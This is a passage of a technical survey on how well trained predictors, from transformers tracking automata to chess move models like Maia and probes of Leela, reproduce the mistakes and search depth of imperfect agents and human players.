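A predictor that can name a chess master's moves can also play them, so it must be able to play as well as the master. This argument is much weaker for mistakes, because predicting bad moves doesn't require playing well. For example, when the stone-game agent faces a pile of 9, a predictor can give each of the agent's moves its correct probability without knowing which one wins.

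### Shortcuts through step-by-step processes

A predictor can also save time by doing many operations at once. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which can combine information from many input positions at once. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied whether a transformer with few layers could reproduce the many steps of a finite automaton, a machine like Moore's.

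Suppose a stone game starts with 21 stones and the players take 3, 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 3 and 2. An observer who subtracts each move as it happens gets piles of 18, 17, 15, 13, 12, 9, 6 and 4, which takes eight subtractions in a row. Another observer adds neighbouring moves in pairs to get 4, 4, 4 and 5, adds those in pairs to get 8 and 9, and adds these to get 17. Subtracting 17 from 21 gives the same final pile of 4. This also takes eight operations, but only four rounds, because the additions within a round can happen at the same time. For a game of 1,000 moves, the additions would take ten rounds.

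The second observer's partial sums describe what a stretch of moves does to *any* pile, so it never computes the pile of 15 left after three moves. Liu and colleagues proved that the same approach works for every finite automaton, so a transformer can follow T steps with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T.

A transformer needs only a fixed number of layers to simulate many automata, however long the input. These *solvable* automata break down into counters and memory units. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects requires an automaton that is not solvable. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can do this for every input length, unless two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

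These shortcuts reduce the number of consecutive steps, but not necessarily the total work. So even if a predictor needs as many operations as the agent, it may finish sooner.

Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 1 to 16 layers, to output the state of an automaton after each of 100 inputs. They tested 19 automata. For every automaton with finitely many states, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. There were far too many possible sequences to memorise.

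The networks were much less accurate on inputs unlike those in training. One task was to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and in training each input was a one with probability 1/2. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from a half, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences, probably because the network counted the ones and then looked up whether that count was odd or even. Only about one training sequence in a thousand has more than 65 ones in 100 inputs, so the network had little chance to learn whether such counts are odd or even. Recurrent networks, which update a state one input at a time, kept perfect accuracy.

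If an agent errs whenever it has seen an odd number of ones, a shallow surrogate could predict its mistakes almost perfectly in training but diverge from the agent when ones become more common.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to report the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. By replacing parts of the models' internal states, they found that the models learned one of two methods. One combined neighbouring rearrangements in longer and longer stretches, like the second observer. The other first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined rearrangements to find the order among the rest. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, even in models with enough layers for it. The method varied between training runs, and the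 odd-or-even method was sometimes much worse on long sequences. Training models on a related task first could steer them towards either method.

It is less clear whether training usually finds such shortcuts. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that proving a solution can be built does not show that a network can learn it. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats when training favours algebraic shortcuts as an open question.

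Large models also have trouble tracking state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into four levels, in which a program sets variables once, overwrites them, updates them from their own values (such as adding 5 to x), or copies and swaps them. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder levels, they got worse as the sequences grew longer, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero on the hardest problems. These models would struggle to predict an agent whose mistakes depended on such a sequence, even though following it takes only simple steps.

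### Mistakes that look random to a limited observer

A predictor that can't do the agent's calculation may still be able to produce mistakes that nobody with limited computing power can tell from the real ones. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a general theorem of this kind in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009).

Let g(x) be the probability that the agent errs in situation x. The process behind g can be as complicated as one likes. A *test* f gives every situation a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the pile is larger than 7 and 0 if it is not. For any class of tests and any tolerance ε, there is a simulator h such that every test f in the class satisfies

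|E[g(x) f(x)] − E[h(x) f(x)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over situations. If the tests are circuits of size s, the simulator's size is at most s times a polynomial in 1/ε. The bound doesn't depend on the cost of the agent's own process.

For example, suppose that piles 1 to 12 come up equally often and that the only test is whether the pile is larger than 7. The stone-game agent errs with probability 2/3 at piles 9, 10 and 11 and never at the others, so the average of g(x) f(x) is 2/12. A simulator that predicts an error probability of 0 for piles 1 to 7 and 0.4 for piles 8 to 12 has the same average, so it passes the test even though its prediction is wrong for every pile above 7.

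A second test, for whether the pile is a multiple of four, exposes the problem. The true average is 0 and the simulator's is 0.8/12, or about 0.067. If the tolerance is 0.05, the simulator fails this test, and lowering its probabilities at multiples of four can correct it.

One of the proofs gives a procedure for building the simulator h. In simplified form, it starts with h = 1/2 everywhere. Whenever the gap on some test f exceeds ε, it adds or subtracts ε·f(x), whichever reduces the gap, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each correction lowers the average of (g − h)² by at least ε². That average starts at no more than 1/4, so the procedure makes at most 1/(4ε²) corrections. With a tolerance of 0.05, the simulator is a combination of at most 100 tests, however complicated the agent is.

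The simulator is built from tests rather than the agent's steps. Trevisan and colleagues stress that it may disagree with g in many situations, as long as no test in the class can separate the situations where its output is too high from those where it is too low.

The squaring agent is an extreme case. Its blunders are fully determined, but if nobody can guess the last digit of the result better than chance without doing the squarings, a simulator that always gives a blunder a probability of 1/2 passes every test that is too small to do the squarings. This simulator is not a surrogate in the strict sense, because the true probability in each situation is 0 or 1.

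If the agent's blunders are fully determined and the class of tests includes one that can compute them, a simulator that passes that test and has the right overall error rate can differ from g by at most 2ε on average. Even then, the theorem requires the simulator only to match the agent's results, not to use its method.

There is also a limit to how much computation a simulator can skip. Trevisan and colleagues proved that for some processes, every simulator of a given size fails some test that is only moderately larger. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) partly avoids this limit by letting the sizes depend on the process. It shows that for every process there is some size s at which a simulator no larger than s passes every test of size up to s^100, with a tolerance of 1/10. But the paper's general bound on s is astronomical, so the result is of little help to a real predictor.

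### What outcome indistinguishability adds

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to predictions. An observer receives either a real record, such as a situation and whether the agent erred, or one whose outcome was drawn from the predictor's probabilities. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* if, for every observer in a given class, the acceptance rates for the two kinds of record differ by at most ε.

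If the observer receives only the record, this is the simulator condition, as Dwork and Tankala explain. It is equivalent to *multiaccuracy*, which *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) defines as being correct on average within each of a chosen collection of groups. If the observer also receives the predicted probability, the predictor must in effect be calibrated within each group. In both cases, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² is enough for observers of size s.

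The amount of computation a predictor needs changes if the observer can also query it about other situations the observer chooses. An observer who can't solve a large problem alone can then check the predictor's answer against its answers to smaller problems. Dwork and colleagues proved that, if a standard assumption about the difficulty of counting patterns in networks holds, there are processes for which such a predictor needs almost as much computation as the process itself. This is good support for the claim about how much computation prediction requires, but again the proof only sets a minimum and doesn't establish which algorithm the predictor must run.

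Log loss doesn't involve follow-up questions of this kind. A predictor that gives the squaring agent's blunders a probability of 1/2 loses one bit each time, just as it would if the agent tossed a coin. Someone who saw only the loss could not tell whether the missing bit was random or the result of a trillion squarings. A predictor that knew the factors would reduce the loss to zero, so there is still an incentive to find the structure, but no observer with limited computation could confirm in advance that it existed.

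*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found that trained transformers can make predictions that look partly random even when the input fully determines the answer. One network had to track which of 12 rearrangements of four objects a sequence had produced. The 12 rearrangements fall into three classes of four. From the 17th step on, the network predicted the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact rearrangement only 24.98% of the time, about what guessing within the class would give. It assigned almost exactly equal probabilities to the four rearrangements in the class, so its loss was about two bits per prediction. Accuracy within the class was also at chance for many other groups of rearrangements.

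### What training can find

The arguments about how much computation a predictor needs apply to predictors that reach the lowest possible loss, but training often stops well short of that. In Christiano's encrypted rock paper scissors, the player who wins a third of the games can only assign a probability of 1/3 to each of the opponent's moves, for a loss of 1.58 bits per move when the minimum is zero. This gap measures how much the encryption hides and can't be used to infer what the player computes.

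A predictor that takes little computation to run can still be hard to find. Suppose a task has 25 features, and an agent errs when an odd number of a particular 12 are present. Checking this takes a dozen additions, but there are 5,200,300 possible sets of 12. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a task of this size with 10% of the labels wrong. Direct training failed, but training succeeded when they first gave the network the running odd-or-even results as hints and then withdrew them one by one.

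The researchers ran a similar experiment with transformers that had to follow an automaton for up to 25 steps. The networks failed to learn the task from the final state alone but succeeded when the training sequences included every intermediate state. As the researchers then removed those states from the training data, the networks could often learn to give the answer at once, sometimes even with a single layer. For a given number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones, which suggests that the networks did not simply move the 25 steps into successive layers. Networks that skipped the intermediate states were again less accurate off-distribution.

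Liu and colleagues trained their networks on the state at every position, which probably explains why direct training worked. When they hid most of the states, their transformers often failed too. It therefore matters a great deal whether a predictor of agents learns from the agent's intermediate steps or only from its actions. A predictor that learns from the intermediate steps may follow them at first and later replace them with a faster method.

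Zhang and Li studied why a network might stay stuck at a partial answer. Each training example pushes the weights towards the exact state, but in the nine networks they measured, the pushes from examples in the same class nearly cancelled out by the 40th step, leaving 0.8% to 3.3% of their combined size. They did not establish that this cancellation keeps the networks from improving.

### Predicting an agent that thinks for hours

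A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts an upper bound on the number of consecutive operations a network can do before it has to output a token. For Google's open 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the bound is 11,662 basic operations.

Suppose the squaring agent does a million squarings a second for an hour, or 3.6 billion in a row. Even if one basic operation could do a whole squaring, the model would have to write more than 300,000 tokens of intermediate steps to do them all. If it has to answer immediately and doesn't know the factors, it can do no better than give a probability of 1/2.

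Most agents that think for hours are not like this, and a predictor with a fixed number of steps can match one in several situations:

- **The agent's thinking has a shallow shortcut.** A person who counts moves for an hour can be predicted by adding them up in pairs. A search can also follow separate lines of play at the same time. But the number of lines grows quickly, and with three options per move a search 20 moves deep has about 3.5 billion of them, so a predictor may run out of room before it runs out of steps.
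- **Training has already done the work.** If similar situations come up often, the predictor can store the results or learn rules of thumb for them, as some neural networks play strong chess without searching.
- **The thinking rarely changes the action.** If a player spends an hour on a position and then usually makes the move that looked best at first, a predictor can skip the hour and lose little.
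- **The agent writes its thinking down.** A transformer does a full pass through its layers for every token, so a long written argument gives it many passes in which to follow the steps.

A predictor that is allowed to write out its working before it answers is no longer limited to a fixed number of steps, but it still has to find a method that works.

An agent is hardest to predict when it thinks for many consecutive steps in a new situation and reveals only its decision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some kinds of planning can't be done in a few consecutive steps, even with parallel computation. They also point out that an exponentially large lookup table can compute anything in a few steps, so these limits apply only to predictors of realistic size. A realistically sized predictor that takes few consecutive steps can still have the right overall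 error rate and good calibration, but it will have to treat some of the agent's systematic errors as random.

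## Truncated search and learned predictors tested against real agents

Two kinds of predictor for an imperfect agent are practical enough to test. A search that stops early may resemble the agent's own procedure, while a network trained on the agent's past moves may not. Researchers have tested both on simulated planners, people playing games and trained game-playing programs. Most of these studies measure how often the predictor's most likely move matches the agent's. A predictor can score well on this measure and still assign the wrong probabilities to mistakes, so the few studies that measure mistakes directly are more informative here.

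### Simulated agents with known limits

Researchers who build the agents themselves can check a predictor's account of an agent against the truth. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, put simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. Before each step, an agent looked a fixed number of steps ahead and scored the places it could reach, using a rule of thumb that weighed each exit's distance and reward. It then usually stepped towards the best-scoring place. The five agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead.

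The researchers compared four predictors on steps held out from training. Two assumed that every agent looked the same number of steps ahead, zero in one and 20 in the other. The third was a softmax noise model, in which better steps are more likely. The fourth, the *latent inference budget model*, assumed the agents' real search method but had to infer each agent's search depth, along with the rewards, from its moves.

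To infer the depth, the model adds up the predictions of every possible depth, weighted by how likely each depth is for that agent:

P(move) = Σ_d P(depth d) × P(move | depth d).

It then adjusts the depth probabilities to make the observed moves as likely as possible. A single search can supply the predictions for every depth because it is an *anytime algorithm*, meaning that it has a usable answer whenever it stops. A search to depth 20 also produces an answer at every smaller depth, which is faster than running a separate search for each.

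| Predictor | Next steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No search | 5% |
| Search 20 steps ahead for every agent | 16% |
| Noise, with an inferred noise level | 20% |
| Search with an inferred depth | 44% |

These scores are low for a choice between four directions, where random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. A predictor that has the rewards wrong can do worse than guessing, because it keeps predicting moves towards the wrong exit. Jacob and colleagues attribute their own model's remaining errors to its reward estimates, since it recovered the five depths almost perfectly. Under the noise model, the five agents did not differ significantly.

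A noise model can't mimic a search limit because the probability it gives an action depends only on how good the action is, not on how hard that is to work out. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when both are easy to find. In a second maze, the route to the orange star is harder to work out but not any longer, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. The noise model has to give the same probabilities in both mazes.

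In the stone game, a noise model has to treat the piles where the three-move agent never errs (5, 6 and 7) the same as those where it guesses (9, 10 and 11). Its best prediction at all six piles is therefore a probability of 2/3 for the winning move and 1/6 for each losing move. This gives an average log loss of 1.25 bits, against a lowest possible average of 0.79. The model predicts too many mistakes at the small piles and too few at the large ones, and more data will not correct either error.

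The maze study is good evidence that a truncated-search model predicts an agent better than a noise model does when the agent truncates its search. But the truncated-search model had the agents' own algorithm built in, and Jacob and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained directly on the agents' moves. The result therefore doesn't show that a predictor needs to search.

### Inferring search budgets for people

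Jacob and colleagues then applied the same method to people, whose algorithm nobody knows. One experiment used records of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. The budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret the words. With players grouped by skill, the inferred-budget model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time, the noise model 83.9%, and a model with no such reasoning 83.3%. The fitted budgets still differed, and the model described the weakest players as always speaking literally and the stronger ones as sometimes reasoning about the listener. This account of the players is interesting, but the difference it rests on hardly affects the predictions.

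The chess model used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and explores promising moves more often. Its budget is the number of positions it examines. A small neural network, trained on about six million human moves, suggested likely moves and evaluated positions. The network alone predicted 42.06% of human moves. Searching 100 positions raised this to 43.64%, and inferring a budget for each group of players raised it to 44.17%.

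The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as one would expect if the budgets measured how much people think. But inferring the budget instead of fixing it at 100 improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

### Why a weakened engine does not make human mistakes

Limiting search depth is the usual way to make chess engines weak enough for people to play against, so these engines offer another test of truncated search. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested whether engines weakened this way play like people of similar strength. They sorted games from the website Lichess into nine groups by the players' skill ratings, from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525. Each group had 10,000 games and about 500,000 positions. The researchers left out each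 player's first five moves, which people often play from memory, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left, which can be close to random.

They limited Stockfish, the leading engine at the time, to depths from 1 to 15. All versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version did best on the strongest players:

| Stockfish's search depth | Moves matched, players rated 1900 |
|---|---|
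| 1 | 39.1% |
| 5 | 35.4% |
| 9 | 39.8% |
| 11 | 40.6% |
| 15 | 41.1% |

Stockfish at depth 15 predicted players of almost every rating better than the shallower versions did, although it matched the moves of players rated 1100 about five percentage points less often than those of players rated 1900. Someone who wants to predict a beginner with Stockfish should therefore use the strongest version, even though it plays far better than the beginner. If a shallow search made the mistakes of a weak player, the shallow versions should have predicted weak players best.

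The researchers also tested Leela, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself. They weakened it by using versions from earlier in its training. The strongest version matched 46% of the moves of players rated 1900, more than any version of Stockfish did, but no version matched players at one skill level much better than players at the others. One intermediate version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

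Weakening an engine makes it err more often, but doesn't make it err where a person would. Suppose a blinkered stone-game player sees every win but never considers taking three stones. At piles of 5, 6, 9 and 10 it always makes the winning move. At 7 and 11, where the winning move is to take three, it takes one or two with equal chances and so always errs. The three-move agent also averages two mistakes over these six piles, but makes them all at 9, 10 and 11. It matches the blinkered player's move at only three of the six piles on average, whereas a perfect player matches it at four. So the perfect player is the better predictor, even though the three-move agent and the blinkered player are equally strong.

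Something similar probably happens in chess. A depth-limited engine misses almost nothing within its search depth and detects nothing beyond it, while a person may follow one forcing line for many moves and overlook a simple capture elsewhere on the board.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues did much better with Maia, a set of nine networks similar to Leela's, each trained on 12 million human games at one rating level. Maia predicts a move from the position and the last few moves, without searching. Its accuracy ranged from 46%, when the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, to almost 53%. Each network did best on players rated close to those in its training data.

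Adding a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search did help in the chess experiments of Jacob and colleagues, but they had fitted the amount of search to human moves, and their network was a weaker predictor to begin with, which left more room for improvement. Later work fits this explanation, since search adds very little to the best predictors.

### How far ahead people look in four-in-a-row

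Chess is so complex that it is hard to estimate how many moves ahead a player looks. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a simpler game, in which players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. They fitted a search model to people's moves and found that better players planned further ahead.

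The model scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and then searches from the most promising moves. It makes human-like mistakes because its scores are noisy, it drops unpromising lines early, and it randomly ignores some patterns before each move, like a person who fails to notice a threat. Only part of its error therefore comes from the limit on its search.

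An estimate of depth is useful only if fitting the model can recover the true depth. Researchers can test this with simulated players by setting the depth, generating moves and checking whether the fit recovers that depth, as it did in the maze. Nobody knows a person's true depth, but a researcher can change something that ought to affect it. When players of four-in-a-row had different time limits for each move, the depth that the model inferred changed with the limit. This is decent evidence that the estimate tracks how much people plan, but weaker evidence that they plan by the model's method, since any procedure that does more with more time could have the same effect.

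People may also plan differently in games they don't know. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compared an expert model, based on the four-in-a-row work, that searches about five moves deep with a model that searches less deeply and scores positions more simply. It concluded that people reason about unfamiliar games with quick, shallow simulation.

Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, measured how much the search model fails to predict. They trained 25 networks of increasing size on about 10.9 million games between people and a computer, played on a mobile version of the game. Performance levelled off as the networks grew, so they used the largest network's performance as an estimate of the best possible. That network predicted the square the player chose 41.7% of the time, with a log loss of 1.87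 per move (natural log).

The search model's loss was about 0.30 higher than the network's, so the network gave the move people actually made about 35% more probability, averaged on a log scale. The researchers then used the network to find positions where the search model went wrong, and tried three changes to the search model. One, which adjusted how the model weighs defence, reduced its loss by 0.03, about a tenth of the gap.

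A general-purpose network predicted people better than the search model did, even though that model had been extensively developed as a theory of how people play this game. The network also closely reproduced other features of human play, such as how near the centre people place their pieces and how often they block a threat. It is therefore a better stand-in for the players than the search model, although it reveals less about how they think.

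### Networks trained on human chess games

Chess predictors have improved considerably since Maia, mostly without search. The scores in the following table are comparable because they all come from the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games in 2022. The test again excludes opening moves and positions where a player is short of time.

| Predictor | Searches before predicting | Human moves matched |
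|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | no | 57.1% |

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. On their own test, it matched 53.25% of moves. Its *perplexity*, which expresses log loss as a number of equally likely options, was 4.07, so its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely moves. The best of the older networks had a perplexity of 4.67. Log loss therefore fell from about 2.2 to 2.0 bits per move.

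Maia-2 is also more consistent across skill levels. Tang and colleagues found that its predicted probability of the correct move rises steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the original Maia. The original networks could predict that players at one level would find the right move, slightly better players would miss it, and still better players would find it.

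Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, a model that treats a chess game as text, with each move as a word. Allie also predicts how long a person would think about each move, and its search examines more positions when a person would think for longer. Overall, search raised the accuracy of its move predictions by only 0.2 percentage points. It improved predictions only for players rated about 2300 and above, who may calculate more or may play moves that are harder to predict without calculation.

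*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which has the highest score of the six and less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie. Its design treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input. Using the same design for a network in the Leela engine made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger. The same kind of network can therefore learn either to play very well or to make people's mistakes, depending on its training data.

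Knowing the earlier moves in a chess game also helps predict a player's next move. They are evidence about the player's plans, habits and blind spots, even though they almost never affect which move is best. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) trained three versions of a predictor and tested them on 1.1 million positions from slower games. With only the position and the players' ratings, the predictor matched 47.61% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.85%, and adding the time left on the clock raised it to 55.23%. The human move was among the full version's five most likely moves 90.95% of the time.

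### Do these predictors make people's blunders?

All of these predictors do worse when the human move is worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found this for Maia, and Tang and colleagues found it for Maia-2, although Maia-2 gives the blunders people make more probability than the original Maia. Kumar S writes that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders and that all earlier predictors have the same problem. The proposed explanation is that blunders are rare, so they have little weight in training, and a model that predicts the most common human move will miss them.

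This explanation is right about the most likely move but not about the whole distribution. Suppose that in some position players make one sound move 70% of the time, another sound move 20% of the time, and two different blunders 5% of the time each. A predictor with these probabilities has a sound move as its most likely move, but if it samples moves from them, it will blunder 10% of the time, as the players do. Log loss rewards accurate probabilities even for rare blunders. A researcher who wants to know whether a predictor makes people's mistakes should therefore look at moves sampled from it.

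Some of this evidence shows predictors blundering too often. Zhang and colleagues had four versions of Allie, along with the original Maia, play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version of Allie didn't search, and drew its moves from the probabilities it assigned for a player of the opponent's rating. Against opponents rated about 2500, it played at a level of about 2136, and the researchers report that versions without search lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. The version whose search depended on the expected thinking time played at about 2528 against the same opponents. Over all opponents, the version without search differed from its opponents' strength by an average of 127 points, and the version with this search by 49.

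A predictor can seem accurate on single moves and still play much too weakly over a whole game. If it gives terrible moves one percentage point too much probability on every turn, it will make at least one extra terrible move in about a third of 40-move games. Search can remove these moves, which may be why it made Allie much stronger but hardly changed how often its most likely move matched the human's.

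The time left on the clock is another source of error. Maia and Maia-3 learn nothing about severe time pressure, because their training data exclude it. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two networks of the same design on games with plenty of time and games with very little. Only one network received the time left, the time limit and the players' recent thinking times. It matched 56.19% of moves, and the other matched 55.46%. The gap widened from 0.73 to 2.45 percentage points when a player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

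They then drew moves from each network and scored them with Stockfish in *centipawns*, hundredths of the value of a pawn. People's moves were on average 60 centipawns worse than the engine's best move when they had plenty of time, and 136 worse when they had almost none. With almost no time left, the network with clock data was within 1.4 centipawns of the human average, while the network without it played 14.9 centipawns better than people. With plenty of time, the network without clock data played worse than people. It had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, just as the noise model in the stone game averages over easy and hard piles.

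The researchers also counted blunders in positions where people really were almost out of time:

| Who chose the moves | Blunders |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Network with the real clock data | 11.4% |
| Network without clock data | 9.5% |
| Network with clock data, given a comfortable clock instead | 9.0% |

The boards were the same in every row, so the drop from 11.4% to 9.0% comes entirely from the change in the clock data. On a separate, more representative set of positions, the same network blundered 5.2% of the time with a full clock and 8.8% with 2% of the time left. The higher rates in the table suggest that players short of time also tend to be in harder positions.

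This is the best evidence so far that a trained predictor can reproduce how often people go wrong, not just their usual moves. But Dziwniel and Lu ran the blunder test on only one fully trained network of each kind, so they don't know how much the rates would vary between training runs. They changed the clock only for the network, so the result describes what the network learned, not how the clock affects people. A network could also match the 11.6% blunder rate while making different blunders from people, for example by missing a queen capture that they see and finding a checkmate that they miss.

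### Predicting agents from their internal states

Researchers can inspect the internals of a trained program, which they can rarely do with a chess player. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much this helps prediction. They used reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, to train agents to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a puzzle impossible to finish.

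A separate network had to predict the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The network always saw the current position and the agent's current action. In some tests it also saw part of the agent's internal computation.

| Agent | How the agent chooses | What the predictor saw inside it | Effect on predicting five actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | searches with a fixed method, using a learned model of the puzzle | the line of play it examined most | from 40% to 87% |
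| Thinker | learns for itself how to search with such a model | all the lines of play it examined | similar gain |
| DRC | has no separate search, but plays better with more time to compute | activity in its hidden layers | moderate gain |
| IMPALA | shows no sign of planning | activity in a late layer | moderate gain |

If errors on the five actions were independent, the 40% and 87% would correspond to about 83% and 97% per action. The plans help because they are already lists of moves, and an agent that searches usually follows the plan it has found. Activity in a hidden layer is harder to interpret. Chung and colleagues point out that the gain for DRC could mean that its hidden layers contain a plan, or just that they encode the puzzle in a form that is easier to learn from.

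They also tried predicting DRC and IMPALA by running them. They trained a model of how the puzzle responds to actions, let a copy of the agent play five steps in it, and gave the predictor the result. When the model of the puzzle was accurate, this predicted the two agents' actions better than MuZero's and Thinker's plans predicted theirs.

When the researchers made the model of the puzzle less accurate, predicting actions by running the agent lost more accuracy than predicting them from a planner's plans. They made the model smaller, made the puzzle ignore a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or showed the agent slightly off its true position. In each case, the copied agent probably met situations unlike any in its training and so behaved differently from the original. A perfect copy of the agent's algorithm can therefore be a poor predictor if its inputs are wrong.

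These experiments don't test whether a predictor can match an error distribution. The agents always took their highest-rated action, so they made no random errors, and Chung and colleagues scored only whether the predicted actions were correct, not the predictor's probabilities. The 40% for MuZero without its plans comes from a predictor trained on at most 50,000 steps of play. A larger predictor with more data might close some of the gap without access to the plans.

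### How close predictors come to the full distribution

No predictor has been shown to come close to the full error distribution of human chess players. Maia-3 scored 57.1%, but nobody knows the highest possible score, so the model could be nearly perfect or missing a great deal. Tang and colleagues note that the maximum must be far below 100%, since even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position.

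Log loss has the same problem. Maia-2's loss is about 2.0 bits per move. If people's choices had 1.9 bits of unavoidable randomness, Maia-2 would be almost as good as possible, but if they had only one bit, half of its loss would be avoidable. The levelling-off that Kuperwajs and colleagues found in four-in-a-row suggests that their best network is near the minimum loss for networks of that kind. But their networks could all have missed the same pattern, just as any network that couldn't do the squarings would fail to predict the squaring agent's blunders. Their network's only input was also the board, and the chess results suggest that adding earlier moves and the clock would have improved its predictions.

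Predictors match averages much more closely. Kuperwajs and colleagues' network matches people's average habits in four-in-a-row almost exactly, and the clock-aware chess network matches the average quality of people's moves at each level of time pressure to within a few centipawns. But an average can hide errors that cancel out. The chess network without clock data would look much closer to human play when averaged over all its positions than it is when players have plenty of time or almost none.

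The direct test would compare the predictor's probabilities with how often players made each move in positions that many people have faced. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did something like this for positions that had occurred more than ten times. They trained a network to predict whether more than 10% of players had blundered in a position, and it was right 76.9% of the time on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of position. The network did not predict which blunders the players made.

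The researchers' specialised networks also predicted blunders far better than the move predictors did. These were early move predictors, and Maia-3 might do better, but this suggests that a network can be good at predicting moves without assigning good probabilities to mistakes.

The direct test needs a lot of data. If players blunder 10% of the time in some position, an estimate from ten games has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points and is nearly useless. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 900 games from that position. Positions that recur this often are almost all in openings and simple endings. In the middlegame, where players have the most to calculate, nearly every position is new, so researchers can check a predictor's probabilities only by averaging over positions they judge similar.

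## What trained predictors turn out to compute inside

Comparing a predictor's moves with the agent's can't show whether the predictor searches, so researchers also examine the internal activity of trained networks, mostly with probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as which piece stands on a square, from that activity. A probe may succeed because the network carries the quantity or because the probe computes it, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network as a control. Interventions, like the kind that separated the stone-game agent from its copies, test whether the network uses the information a probe finds.

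### A network that learned from a search

The chess engine Leela combines a Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. One output of the network, the *policy*, guides the search by giving each legal move a probability. Training pushes these probabilities towards the share of visits that the search gives each move. The policy is therefore a predictor, and the search is the agent it predicts. The search visits positions one after another, but the network makes its prediction in a single pass through its layers.

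In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a 15-layer chess network, trained on the searches of an earlier model, looks ahead. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for a particular square. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should contain information about the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move.

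To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that misled the strong network but hardly affected the weak one. They then ran the strong network on the original position and replaced its activity on one square with its activity from the altered position. Replacing the activity on the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no obvious role averaged 0.55.

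One attention head carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

This is strong evidence that the network represents a line of play and uses it, which is one part of the search. A search also compares lines, which Jenner and colleagues did not test for. They also chose positions where looking ahead was especially likely to help, so the network may handle ordinary positions by rules of thumb.

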